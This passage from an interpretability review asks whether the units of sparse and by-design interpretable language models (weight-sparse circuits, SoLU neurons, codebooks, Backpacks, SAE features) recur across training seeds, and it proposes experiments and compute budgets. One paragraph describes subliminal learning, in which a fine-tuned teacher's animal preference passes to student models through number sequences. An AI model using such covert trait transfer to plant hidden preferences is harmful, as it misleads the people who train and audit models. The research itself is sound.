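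Removing nodes shrinks the residual stream, and the model's final normalisation then scales it back up, which can make a few weak signals look sufficient. One possible fix, holding the normalisation at its original strength, made the circuits larger. It also improved their generalisation in the larger of two models but worsened it in the smaller one.

Circuits vary between extractions in dense models too. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits extracted from the same model using different samples of text. All of them passed the paper's tests of faithfulness, but the Jaccard indices between their sets of connections ranged from 0.37 to 0.79. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports 330 circuits extracted from one GPT-2 model on one task, with varying settings. All but 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections were absent from every circuit,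 but only 7 of those 464 appeared in more than 80% of the circuits. A Jaccard index of 0.5 between circuits from two retrained models could therefore come entirely from the extraction.

### Reading single weights without pruning

One way to avoid this noise is to interpret the weights directly, without first choosing a task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tried this on the sparse code model from Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from the replication, and the smallest of the main Pythia models. For each weight, they find the tokens on which the model's predictions change if the weight is set to zero. They then give the most affected passages to a language model, which writes up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters. Each rule is a short computer program, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

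A good rule should apply only to the tokens where the weight matters, and to all of them. Suppose the model's loss is 3.0000 with the weight and 3.0010 without it. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies gives 3.0001, the rule recovers 90% of the effect. If restoring it only on the other tokens gives 3.0009, those tokens account for 10%. The rule's score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.9. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim require a score of at least 0.75 and reject rules that apply to more than half of all tokens.

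They then scored each rule on ten new samples of text. By their strictest test, 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from the sparse code model were interpretable, as were 9.6% in the other sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in the two dense models. A conference abstract of the same work, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones. Those figures match the results of a looser test on a single new sample.

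One neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and the rules for its nine incoming weights include separate ones for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. A weight in the quote-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. No rule that uses only the current token can describe this weight, because a quote mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. The best such rule scored −0.98, while a rule that could also use the eight previous tokens scored 0.83.

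These rules would be convenient for comparing seeds because they refer to tokens, like the graphs that Foote and colleagues built for SoLU neurons, so nobody has to match channels or prune anything first. They also seem fairly repeatable. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between weights did not depend on which text sample Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim used, compared with 47% in Pythia. Switching the language model that writes the rules had a larger effect, changing the share of interpretable weights by up to 30 percentage points.

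But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what it computes, so two weights with the same rule could push predictions in opposite directions. Most rules also test only a single token. Any model trained on Python will probably have some weight that matters at "import", so finding one in each of two runs would be weak evidence that they share a circuit. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested existing models without retraining them, so it isn't known how often the same rules would come back.

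## Should sparsity or discreteness force a single solution?

Mathematicians have proved that sparsity forces a single solution under certain conditions, but trained language models don't meet them. The proofs also address a simpler problem than retraining, because they show when a fixed collection of vectors has only one sparse description, whereas a retrained model produces new vectors too. They apply most directly to SAEs and codebook features, less so to weight-sparse transformers, and hardly at all to Backpack models, which don't have to be sparse.

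### What the uniqueness theorems prove

Suppose every activation vector is a multiple of one of m feature directions, so the vectors lie on m lines through the origin. Describing each vector with a single direction, using only m directions in total, requires one direction along each line. Rotating these directions would move them off the lines, so the data determine the features apart from their order and scale. If each vector instead combines two features, the vectors lie on planes, and each feature's direction is the line where the planes containing it meet.

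Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a general version. Each data vector is y = Aa, where the columns of A are the m features and the code a has at most k nonzero entries. Their result needs two conditions:

- No two k-sparse codes give the same vector. The directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) break this condition for k = 2, because (2, 1) equals both 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) and (1, 0) + (1, 1).
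- The data contain enough examples of every possible set of k active features.

Any other k-sparse description that reproduces the data exactly with m directions must then have the same features and codes, up to order and scale.

With randomly drawn codes, k + 1 examples of each set are enough. For 4,096 features with 40 active at once, a modest size for an SAE, that is about 10⁹⁸ examples. The theorem doesn't show that this many are necessary, and the requirement is far lower when there are only as many features as dimensions. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (2012) proves uniqueness for that case, and *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which roughly r log r examples suffice for r features if at most about √r are active together. For 768 features, r log r is about 5,000. But a model with superposition has more features than dimensions,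 so these results don't cover it.

Independent component analysis (ICA) relies on independence instead of sparsity. It treats each vector as a linear mixture of statistically independent hidden sources. The sources are unique up to order and scale if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as there are sources and at most one source is Gaussian. The joint distribution of two independent Gaussian sources with equal variance keeps the same shape after any rotation, so the original sources can't be identified from the data.

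Both approaches need linear mixtures, and neural networks aren't linear. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, argue that training can make up for this. They draw on a theorem about classifiers that assumes a particular process generates the data from hidden variables. Under that assumption, a classifier that reaches the lowest possible loss represents those variables up to a linear map, and sparse coding could then recover the variables themselves. Language models are a kind of classifier, since they predict the next token. If the argument held for them, two retrained models would contain the same features, though their representations could differ by a linear map.

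### Which conditions language models break

Klindt and colleagues note that the classifier theorem assumes as many dimensions as hidden variables, an assumption that superposition contradicts. Another problem is that nobody knows how many features a language model has. In the example of the m lines, having one direction too few forces some lines to share a direction, while having one too many lets the spare direction duplicate any of the others.

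*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs learn nearly the same features and codes under more realistic conditions: both reconstruct the data well, features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions, and features occur in varied enough combinations. For example, each feature must sometimes be the only one that two inputs share.

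Nested features violate that last requirement. If every text about dogs also activates "animal", two texts can never have only "dog" in common. The SAE can then replace its "dog" direction with "dog plus some animal" and lower the activation of "animal" to compensate. Both versions use the same number of active features. Features that often, but not always, occur together are less of a problem, but the examples that separate them may be rare.

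Real reconstructions are also imperfect. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE has unique features if it is exactly sparse and has zero reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues tested how far practice falls short of this, using both synthetic data and activations from Pythia-160M. They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with a version that allows negative activations, discourages overlapping directions and computes its codes in several steps:

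| Data | SAE | Reconstruction error | Similarity of matched features across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 4,096 random directions | TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 |
| Synthetic, 4,096 random directions | modified | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | modified | 0.148 | 0.797 |

On synthetic data generated from a sparse dictionary of features, the modified SAE recovered those features almost perfectly from every seed. On Pythia, it reconstructed the activations better than the ordinary SAE, but its features matched slightly less well across seeds. Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier. But Pythia's activations may not come from a sparse dictionary, in which case better optimisation wouldn't produce agreement.

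They also proved that the same features don't guarantee the same codes. Two SAEs could both learn the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), yet encode (2, 1) in the two ways shown above.

### Why retrained models might still converge

The theorems give sufficient conditions, so models that don't meet them could still converge on the same solution. Several factors described earlier favour this: weight sparsity rules out most rotations, some designs discourage spreading a concept over many parts, and all runs learn from the same text.

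Work on images shows that a shared sparse structure can persist through a change of coordinates. Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment in which researchers used a random matrix to compress small patches of natural images to half their original size, then learned sparse codes for the compressed patches. The learned directions looked like noise, but correlating the activity of each code entry with the original patches recovered the same edge-like patterns that sparse coding finds in uncompressed images. Two retrained models could similarly have units that respond to the same inputs even though their vectors look unrelated. Natural images may be an easy case, though, because edges are so common in them.

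### Two sparse networks for one function

Even exact sparsity and perfect training can leave a tie. Consider a network that takes three numbers and outputs the gap between the largest and the smallest. Here are two ways to compute it:

Network A: ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₃) + ReLU(x₃ − x₁)

Network B: ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₃ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₃)

| Inputs | Neurons in A | Neurons in B | Output of both |
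|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 4 | 4 |
| (5, 1, 3) | 4, 0, 0 | 0, 2, 2 | 4 |

The two networks give the same output for every input. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, so A's output minus B's is (x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ − x₃) + (x₃ − x₁), which is zero. Each network has three neurons, six incoming weights and three outgoing weights, all of size 1. Both networks also have the same total activation on any given input, so a penalty on activations wouldn't favour either one.

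Yet no neuron in A has the same role as a neuron in B. If the inputs are independent draws from the same normal distribution, each neuron's best match in the other network has a correlation of only about 0.43. Swapping x₁ and x₂ turns A into B, so training should produce A and B equally often if neither the data nor the starting weights are biased toward a particular input.

The tie breaks if one of the neurons is also useful for something else. If the model also has to output ReLU(x₁ − x₂), A already has a neuron that computes this, while B would need a fourth. A language model uses the same weights to predict all kinds of text, which could break many such ties, though probably not all of them.

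### How many explanations fit one small network?

Ties also occur within a single trained network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to test every possible explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They removed every possible combination of its parts and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they found an average of about 536 consistent ways to label its neurons as logic gates, such as AND or OR.

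They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons whose values behaved like the algorithm's intermediate steps when swapped between inputs. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, in 159 places altogether. Keeping only the sparsest explanations still left more than one.

XOR has only four input combinations, so many explanations may fit by coincidence. A richer task should rule more of them out. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks on more logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell until there were four gates, with no clear further change after that. Network size had a large effect, with the median number of labelled circuits rising from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Weight-sparse training might therefore reduce the ambiguity by leaving fewer parts to combine. But even among the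 smallest networks, none had exactly one labelled circuit.

### Several circuits for one task in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found a similar problem in a real language model, GPT-2. Their main task uses sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should give "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They searched for a small set of connections that does this task on its own, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

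The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both produced the right name every time. They shared 96 connections, a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46, so the circuits overlapped about twice as much as expected by chance, even though the search discouraged overlap.

Chen and colleagues also ran 20 searches without this penalty, varying only the random start. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all 20 circuits, which they take as evidence against a common core. But the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance. Twenty independent random sets of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all 20, and would use about 15,000 connections in total. Part of the overlap also matters a great deal, since a core of 11 connections, found by repeating the searches with the penalty,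 chose the right name over 90% of the time, and three of those connections alone did so 86.7% of the time.

When Chen and colleagues banned the three connections, the search could no longer find a circuit that did the whole task well. It succeeded when they treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. They conclude that no connection is indispensable, but the results seem to fit a middle position better, with a small core that most solutions use and many interchangeable additions.

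The overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair had a Jaccard index of 0.064 when circuits only had to choose the right name, and 0.340 when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues explain the ambiguity by arguing that a large model contains so many possible sets of connections that some very different ones will give nearly the same answer, and that a circuit can be quite inaccurate and still choose correctly between two names.

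These circuits all come from the same model, so they don't show what retraining would change. Two retrained models could each contain all of them. But this kind of redundancy gives training more ways to reach the same loss.

### How a hard choice preserves early luck

Sparse training could also make runs less alike than dense training does. Suppose a model has to multiply a number by 1 and has two connections that can do it, so any weights with w₁ + w₂ = 1 are perfect. Gradient descent on the squared error changes both weights by the same amount. The model then has to drop the smaller weight and continue training:

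| | Starting weights | After dense training | After keeping one weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | (0.30, 0.31) | (0.495, 0.505) | (0, 1) |
| Run 2 | (0.31, 0.30) | (0.505, 0.495) | (1, 0) |

The runs end up almost identical without the limit, but with it, a starting difference of 0.01 determines which connection is the only one a run uses. This happens because a dropped weight starts each step from zero, as in weight-sparse transformers. In this example, sparsity makes each run easier to read but makes the two runs harder to match. Codebooks have the same problem, since a code that starts slightly closer to an activation can remain the one assigned to it.

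There is some evidence of this effect in circuit extraction. Chen and colleagues tested several methods, including ACDC, which goes through a model's connections one at a time and removes those that seem unimportant. ACDC visits the attention heads in a layer in an arbitrary order. When they changed only that order, the resulting circuits shared 174 of the 608 connections that appeared in at least one. Early removals evidently affect which later ones look safe. Nobody appears to have measured how often the same thing happens while a sparse model trains.

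Making units discrete can remove continuous variation between solutions, such as rotating two features by any angle, but it can still leave several separate solutions.

### When labels fix the names

Concept-bottleneck language models avoid the matching problem by naming their units in advance. Developers label text with concepts such as "medical" or "polite", train one unit to score each concept, and make the model predict from those scores. Every retrained model then has a "medical" unit. But the unit's presence isn't evidence that the model would have found the concept on its own, and the computation around the unit can still change between training runs.

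*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) sets out a theory of what it means for a model's concepts to agree with a person's. Under this theory, if a person judges that a change to the input increases a concept, the model's score for that concept must also increase. For example, enlarging a picture of an apple should raise its "size" score, but the theory doesn't specify by how much. Two runs could therefore score the same concept on different scales.

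The labels also don't determine how the model recognises a concept. One run might detect medical text from words like "patient" and another from drug names. If the two clues nearly always occur together in the labelled text, both runs fit the labels equally well.

The same applies to how the model uses its concepts. Barbiero and colleagues require the concepts alone to determine the output. But suppose "medical" and "formal" always have the same score in the training data. A model could weight them 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 0.5 and 0.5, and make identical predictions there. On an informal medical text, where the scores are 1 and 0, the outputs would be 1, 0 and 0.5. Barbiero and colleagues also require the rules for combining concepts to be simple enough for the user to follow, which leaves fewer alternatives but would allow all three of these. Labels can therefore guarantee that retrained models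 have units with the same names, but not that they compute or use those units in the same way.

### Two readings of instability

If retrained models learn different units, there may be no privileged set, because several sets serve the model equally well. Chen and colleagues take this view of circuits. Alternatively, one best set may exist but training finds it imperfectly. Klindt and colleagues lean towards this explanation when they suggest that weak encoders may be why SAE features aren't always unique, as do Nelson and colleagues when they identify optimisation as the barrier.

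| | No privileged set | One set, found imperfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with equally low loss | often have different units | have mostly the same units |
| Longer or better training | disagreement levels off | disagreement keeps shrinking |
| A run that lacks a recurring unit | predicts just as well | predicts worse |
| Further training from the best-recurring units | some units drift to alternatives | the units stay where they are |

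The evidence so far comes from SAEs and favours the first reading, at least for some features. As described earlier, more training reduced the number of unstable features only up to a point, and removing those features did little damage. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* also built an SAE from the features that recurred most often and trained it further, and some of them changed into features that recur less often. This bears on the last row of the table, because training should have left the recurring features unchanged if they were the single best set.

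But about half of the features in those SAEs recurred in nearly every run, as the second reading predicts. The two readings may each be right about different units. Widely used units could have one best form, while rarer units could have several equally good ones.

A third possibility is that a true set of features exists but other sets achieve the same training loss. This happened in the synthetic experiment where SAEs recovered a plane but not the features in it. Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so this case would look the same as having no privileged set, and better optimisation wouldn't help. Developers would have to change the training objective or the data so that one set had a lower loss than the rest.

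## What experiments would settle the question?

Training each design several times from verified seeds and matching the units between runs would settle most of the question. Nobody has done this, although it needs few new methods and, for small models, only modest compute.

### Which models to train

The study needs all four designs and ordinary dense transformers, trained on the same text with the same tokenizer. Choosing the tokenizer is difficult because the designs use very different vocabulary sizes. Hewitt and colleagues' Backpacks have about 50,000 tokens, which keeps most English words whole and makes senses easier to read. Gao and colleagues use only 2,048. They also give their models a bigram table, which scores every possible next token from the current token alone, so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs. The table has about 4 million entries with 2,048 tokens,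 but would have 2.5 billion with 50,257, far more than the rest of the model. A reasonable compromise is to use 4,096 tokens and train on a mix of simple children's stories and Python code. The table then has 17 million entries, and most words in the stories should still be single tokens.

Each design needs a dense comparison model that predicts text about equally well, since a weaker model may have fewer features to reproduce. For SoLU models and Backpacks, a dense model of similar size is enough. For weight-sparse models, the dense model must be much smaller. Using an early checkpoint of a larger dense model instead would take less compute but would bias the comparison, because the share of recurring neurons in GPT-2 rose during training.

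The number of active units should match too. SAEs agree less with each other as the number of active features rises, so it would be unfair to compare a codebook with 8 active codes to an SAE with 64 active features. Researchers can set k, the number of active units, to the same value for the SAE as for the codebook. Neuron activations are rarely exactly zero, so for neurons researchers can count how many of the largest activations are needed to supply, say, 90% of a layer's output.

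Every dense run also gets its own SAEs, fitted with three extraction seeds, so the post-hoc method starts from scratch in each run, as the by-design models do. Anyone who excludes collapsed SAE features should report how many there were. The exact cutoff for collapse may not matter much, because in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* the cosines between features' encoder and decoder directions fell into two clearly separate groups.

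### Separating initial weights from data order

Seventeen runs per design are enough to separate the two:

| Runs | Initial weights | Data order | What the pairs show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–8 | all different | all different | both changed (28 pairs) |
| 1 and 9–12 | all as in run 1 | all different | data order alone (10 pairs) |
| 1 and 13–16 | all different | all as in run 1 | initial weights alone (10 pairs) |
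| 1 and 17 | same | same | hardware and software noise (1 pair) |

The researchers should pack the text into fixed-length sequences before shuffling it, so that a new data order doesn't also cut the documents in new places. They should also save the initial weights and the exact order of the sequences, and check both before training. This would help avoid mislabelling like that in the PolyPythias models, because of which *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* had to train two models with new initial weights and reproduce Pythia-160M in the same software environment to get a clean comparison.

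That paper's main experiment suggests that initial weights can have a lasting effect. A "teacher" model, fine-tuned to prefer one animal, generated sequences of numbers, and "student" models trained on those numbers picked up some of the preference. When teacher and student came from Pythia models with the same initial weights but different data orders, 47% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student. The figure was 16% when only the initial weights differed and 19% when both differed. Shared initial weights gave no such advantage in the study's OLMo models, and the experiment measured behaviour rather than units. Still, the Pythia result is a good reason not to assume that two runs from the same initial weights are as independent as two runs from different ones.

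### How many seeds are enough?

Five runs give ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, because each run appears in four of them. In the worst case, each run adds its own amount to the score of every pair it belongs to. Averaging all the pairs from n runs is then only as precise as averaging n/2 independent pairs, so the ten pairs can give as little precision as two and a half independent ones.

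Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, address a similar problem in fine-tuning research. They fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, four times on the same examples with different seeds. For each version, they recorded which SAE features in two layers tend to be active together and kept the 10,000 strongest links. Two fine-tuned versions differed by 0.034 to 0.038, measured as one minus the Jaccard index, while fine-tuned versions differed from the original by 0.057 to 0.061. A researcher with only one fine-tuned model would have attributed the whole difference from the original to fine-tuning, although two reruns differ from each other by more than half as much.

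They also prove a limit on what reruns can show. If the original model were just like another rerun, the chance that all its distances to k reruns would exceed all the distances between those reruns would be at most 1/(k + 1). The argument can't support a p-value below that bound, which is 1/6 for five reruns, however large the observed difference is.

A related rule from the same paper helps to compare two designs. If n₁ scores from one and n₂ scores from the other are interchangeable, their ranges fail to overlap with probability at most

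2 n₁! n₂! / (n₁ + n₂)!

To apply this rule to agreement between runs, one should use each run in only one pair, so that the scores are independent:

| Runs per design | All pairs | Worth at least | Pairs that share no run | Lowest possible p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 8 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 0.029 |
| 10 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 0.008 |

Estimating a design's score therefore takes at least five runs, and showing a significant difference between designs from ranks alone takes at least eight runs of each. A test that assumes a distribution could need fewer runs, but nobody has enough retrained by-design models to check the assumption. Even with eight runs per design, a true difference of 0.05 between SoLU and GELU could easily go unnoticed. If the scores of individual pairs have a standard deviation of 0.04, the average for one design has a standard error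 of up to 0.02, and the difference between two designs has a standard error of up to 0.028.

The researchers also need to decide in advance what to do with failed runs. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* describes a 410-million-parameter PolyPythias run (seed 3) that failed in training and developed quite differently from the others. Including such a run could make a design look unrepeatable, but dropping it without reporting it would hide a real weakness. Reporting the results with and without failed runs avoids both problems.

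### The order of the analysis

1. Repeat every extraction on the same model to find the repeatability ceiling. Five repeats would be a reasonable minimum for SAEs and pruned circuits. Neurons, codes and sense vectors need only a second reading of the same text.
2. Compute the chance baselines: randomly mixed layers for neurons, shifted activation records for codes, wrongly paired senses for Backpacks, and random sets of the same size for circuits. Then apply the same matching to the untrained starting weights, which shows how much agreement the architecture produces before the model has learned anything.
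3. Choose each unit's partner on one half of the held-out text and score the pair on the other half, so that lucky matches don't inflate the score. The 100 million tokens that Gurnee and colleagues used would be a sensible amount, because even a code that is active once in a million tokens would then be active about 50 times in each half.
4. Report the whole distribution of match scores. A graph showing the share of units above every possible threshold avoids an argument about whether 0.5 or 0.7 is the right one.
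5. Weight each unit by its causal effect.
6. Swap matched units between runs, and swap wrongly matched ones for comparison.
7. Compare small subspaces, then algorithms.

The researchers should carry out all seven steps regardless of the early results. If they looked for shared algorithms only after individual units had failed to match, they could keep loosening the standard until something recurred.

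Averages over a whole population of units can't replace the fourth step. Borobia and colleagues matched fewer than 4% of SAE features between seeds, yet this percentage changed in nearly the same way across pairs of seeds as they pruned the language model. Sheng and Fu got the same ranking of their training methods by circuit size when they repeated the extraction, but they warn that this doesn't show that the extractions found the same components.

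For the fifth step, let sᵢ be unit i's match score, rescaled between chance and the ceiling, and let wᵢ be the rise in loss when it is removed (counting any fall as zero). The weighted score is

Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Suppose one neuron has an effect of 9 and a score of 0.9, and nine neurons each have an effect of 1 and a score of 0.1. The plain average score is 0.18, but the average weighted by effect is 0.5, because half of the total effect comes from the neuron that recurs.

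Experiments have to measure each unit's effect by removing it, because counting its connections is informative but would give many units the wrong weight. Sheng and Fu ranked attention heads by the number of selected connections passing through them, then removed each of the 1,024 heads in turn. In their 75%-sparse model, 46 of the 90 top-ranked heads (ten for each of nine tasks) were among the 100 with the largest effects, compared with about 9 expected by chance. In the dense model, 31 of the 90 were.

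When an experiment removes random units as a comparison, the result can depend on which units are drawn. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports a check that removed random sets of attention heads from two models with about a billion parameters, using eight extra random draws. The results hardly varied in OLMo 1B, but in Pythia 1B they depended heavily on which heads were drawn. The paper recommends at least five draws when the effect is large or in an unexpected direction.

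All the runs should also use the same type of GPU. When Chen and colleagues rebuilt their record of linked features on a different type, it changed about as much as it did between two seeds. This difference had already misled them about one fine-tuning method, where the number of runs that seemed to stand out from the reruns rose from 0 to 2 to 4 out of four as training got longer. When they rebuilt everything on one type of GPU, the counts became 3, 1 and 3. Codebooks and weight-sparse models could have the same problem, because both keep only the highest-scoring items, and a rounding error can change which items those are.

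Finally, the published results should include the kind of circuit, the extraction rule and its threshold, how ties are broken, the random baseline, and the level at which the circuits are compared. Sheng and Fu ask for these details in any circuit study.

### Planting a mechanism that the comparison should find

If the study found little agreement, critics could reasonably say the matching had failed. The researchers can test this by planting known mechanisms. Sheng and Fu mention Tracr and InterpBench, two tools for evaluating interpretability methods on transformers whose mechanisms are known, but a study of retraining needs some controls of its own.

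The simplest control is to copy a trained model, renumber the copy's neurons, flip the signs of some channels where the architecture allows it, and add a little noise to the weights. The matching method should pair nearly every unit with its altered copy. A stricter control is to add the same small circuit to two models before training and keep its weights fixed while everything else trains from different seeds. The comparison should find that circuit in both models. Researchers could also plant circuits with stronger and weaker effects to find the weakest one that the method detects reliably.

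A third control should produce a mismatch. The two three-neuron networks in the previous section compute the same function with different neurons. If the researchers plant one network in each model, the comparison should show the same behaviour but different units. If it shows matching neurons instead, the method is too lenient.

During training, the model could learn to do a planted circuit's task without using the circuit. To rule this out, researchers should remove the circuit after training and confirm that performance on the task falls.

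### A decisive test for each design

SoLU and GELU layers have weights of the same shape, so a SoLU run and a GELU run can start from identical weights and train on the same text in the same order. Adding GELU runs with the extra LayerNorm would show how much of any difference comes from LayerNorm. Raters would then label about 200 neurons of each kind, without knowing the kind or whether the neuron recurs. If SoLU reliably gives the same features their own neurons, a larger share of readable neurons should recur in SoLU than in GELU. If the features that get their own neurons vary randomly between runs, many readable SoLU neurons should have no match in the other run. Their features should still be present there, spread over several neurons, so a regression on the whole layer should predict them well.

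For codebooks, the finite state machine is the best starting point because its true states are known. Researchers would retrain the transformer eight times, add codebooks with k = 1, and compare the resulting groupings with the adjusted Rand index. They should pool the codes from all the MLP layers, because a retrained model may store a state in a different layer. Fitting several codebooks to a single transformer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the codebooks.

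This test would be more informative if the machine included ten pairs of states that share nine of their ten successors. When each state has ten random successors out of 100, two states share only about one on average, so there is little reason to merge any particular pair. If every run merges the ten built-in pairs and few others, the task determines the codes. If the merged pairs still vary from run to run, chance has a large effect on them. The next experiment should use the language models, with k = 8, and match codes by when they are active, excluding codes that never are.

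A Backpack makes an unusually direct swap possible. The researchers would first centre the senses and use their vocabulary scores to find the best ordering of run B's 16 senses. Then they would run the text through run A to get its context weights, and use those weights to add up run B's sense vectors. Run B's own output vectors would turn the sum into scores:

score of w = e_w(B) · Σⱼ Σₗ αₗᵢⱼ(A) C(xⱼ)_π(l)(B)

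Here π is the ordering that matches run B's senses to run A's. Neither rotations nor offsets between senses affect these scores. If the loss stays close to that of the original runs, the senses have the same roles in both. If the loss is no better than with a random ordering, the senses don't have the same roles. The regression test could still show that run B contains the same information in a different mixture.

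The weight-sparse models should have about 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, as in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Researchers would find the quote-closing circuit in one run, match its neurons and channels to those of another run by their activations on ordinary code, and check whether the matched units are connected in the same way. Extreme sparsity makes this a powerful test. The original circuit has nine connections, and nine random pairs of units would have less than a 1% chance of including a connected pair. In Sheng and Fu's 75%-sparse models, nine random pairs would include more than two connected pairs on average. Some units have many more connections than others, so the baseline should shuffle the connections while keeping the number of connections at each unit the same.

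This approach doesn't require pruning the second model, which removes one source of extraction noise. The researchers should still prune every run several times, in case a run closes strings in a completely different way. They should also allow a pair of channels in one run to match a pair in another, because two runs can divide the quote signals between their channels differently.

Varied text matters most for this design. Sheng and Fu's models solved about 96% of proofs in the usual format but fewer than 3% after changes such as placing the goal first. A circuit learned from such uniform examples may depend on the format as much as on the logic. If two training runs produce the same circuit, the uniform examples may be the reason.

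### What the study would cost

A standard estimate of training compute is 6 × parameters × tokens. For Sheng and Fu's supervised runs, this gives 6 × 415.7 million × 5 billion, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The same amount would train a 200-million-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, which is a suitable size for most of the study. Training Gao and colleagues' larger published example, with 475 million parameters, for one pass through their 35-billion-token dataset takes about 1.0 × 10²⁰ operations.

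| Part of the study | Runs | Operations per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense models | 17 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| SoLU models | 17 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Backpack models | 17 | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Codebooks added to the dense models | 17 | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.2 × 10²⁰ |
| Weight-sparse models | 17 | 1.0 × 10²⁰ | 17 × 10²⁰ |
| SAEs on one layer of each dense model | 51 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 0.3 × 10²⁰ |

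The codebook row is based on a tenth of the original training text, and the SAE row is based on 1 billion tokens. The total is about 2.4 × 10²¹ operations. Gao and colleagues give the peak speed of an H100, a common data-centre GPU, as about 989 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that speed, the study would take about nine days on eight GPUs. It would actually take longer, because finding the largest weights and activations during sparse training also takes a lot of time, and Gao and colleagues retune the learning rate for every experiment. The extra GELU runs and the small dense partners for the weight-sparse models would add somewhat more.

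Pruning could take more compute than all the training. Gao and colleagues run 256 prunings for each model and task, and each step processes up to 32,768 tokens. If each pruning takes 500 steps, covering 20 tasks in all 17 models would take about 4 × 10²¹ operations. Pruning for only three tasks in the eight main runs, plus four full repeats on one model for the ceiling, would reduce this to about 4 × 10²⁰.

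A group with less compute could drop the weight-sparse models, which account for nearly three quarters of the training. The best models to start with would then be SoLU models and Backpacks, since neither needs an extraction step.

### What public models allow now

OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models* covers the models behind Gao and colleagues' results. It includes the 118-million-parameter model with the quote-closing circuit, the 475-million-parameter model with the bracket-counting circuit, two bridged models, three dense models of different widths, and a series that varies in size and sparsity. None of the descriptions identifies two models that differ only in seed. Some useful comparisons are possible anyway:

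- Prune both bridged models for the quote-closing task. They share a dense partner, so this is probably the closest thing to a seed comparison at this level of sparsity.
- Look for the quote-closing circuit in the 475-million-parameter model. OpenAI trained the 118-million-parameter model with an older method, so the two differ in more than size. A close match would therefore be impressive, but a poor one would be hard to interpret.
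- Compare circuits from different rounds of pruning. The release describes four versions of the procedure, two of them based on the published algorithm. Where two versions cover the same model and task, their overlap gives a rough idea of the ceiling.

The series that varies in size and sparsity needs more caution because two models of the same size could have started from the same initial weights. If they did, high agreement between them would be little evidence that models trained from new seeds learn the same units. The larger model is also available as a standalone model, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, and people can browse the neurons of a sparse model from Gao and colleagues on Neuronpedia.

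Retrained dense models are much easier to find. The PolyPythias models, which van der Wal and colleagues released for research of this kind, and the GPT-2 models that Gurnee and colleagues studied can supply the dense baseline. A group needn't use all ten PolyPythias runs at each size, since *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) used five to save compute.

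| Available models or code | Do any models differ only in seed? | Best use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse models | none described as such | quote-closing circuits in the two bridged models |
| Sheng and Fu's training and extraction code | yes, once retrained: three seeds at five sparsity levels | neuron-level matching, random tie-breaking and chance baselines |
| PolyPythias, main runs | yes, with initial weights and data changed together | dense baseline; bases for codebooks |
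| PolyPythias, "data-seed" runs | yes, with the same initial weights | effect of data order in dense models |
| PolyPythias, "weight-seed" runs | no new initial weights, despite the name | noise between near-identical runs |
| GPT-2, five runs at two sizes | yes | dense baseline |
| NeelNanda's SoLU models | none described as such | retraining from the published initial weights |

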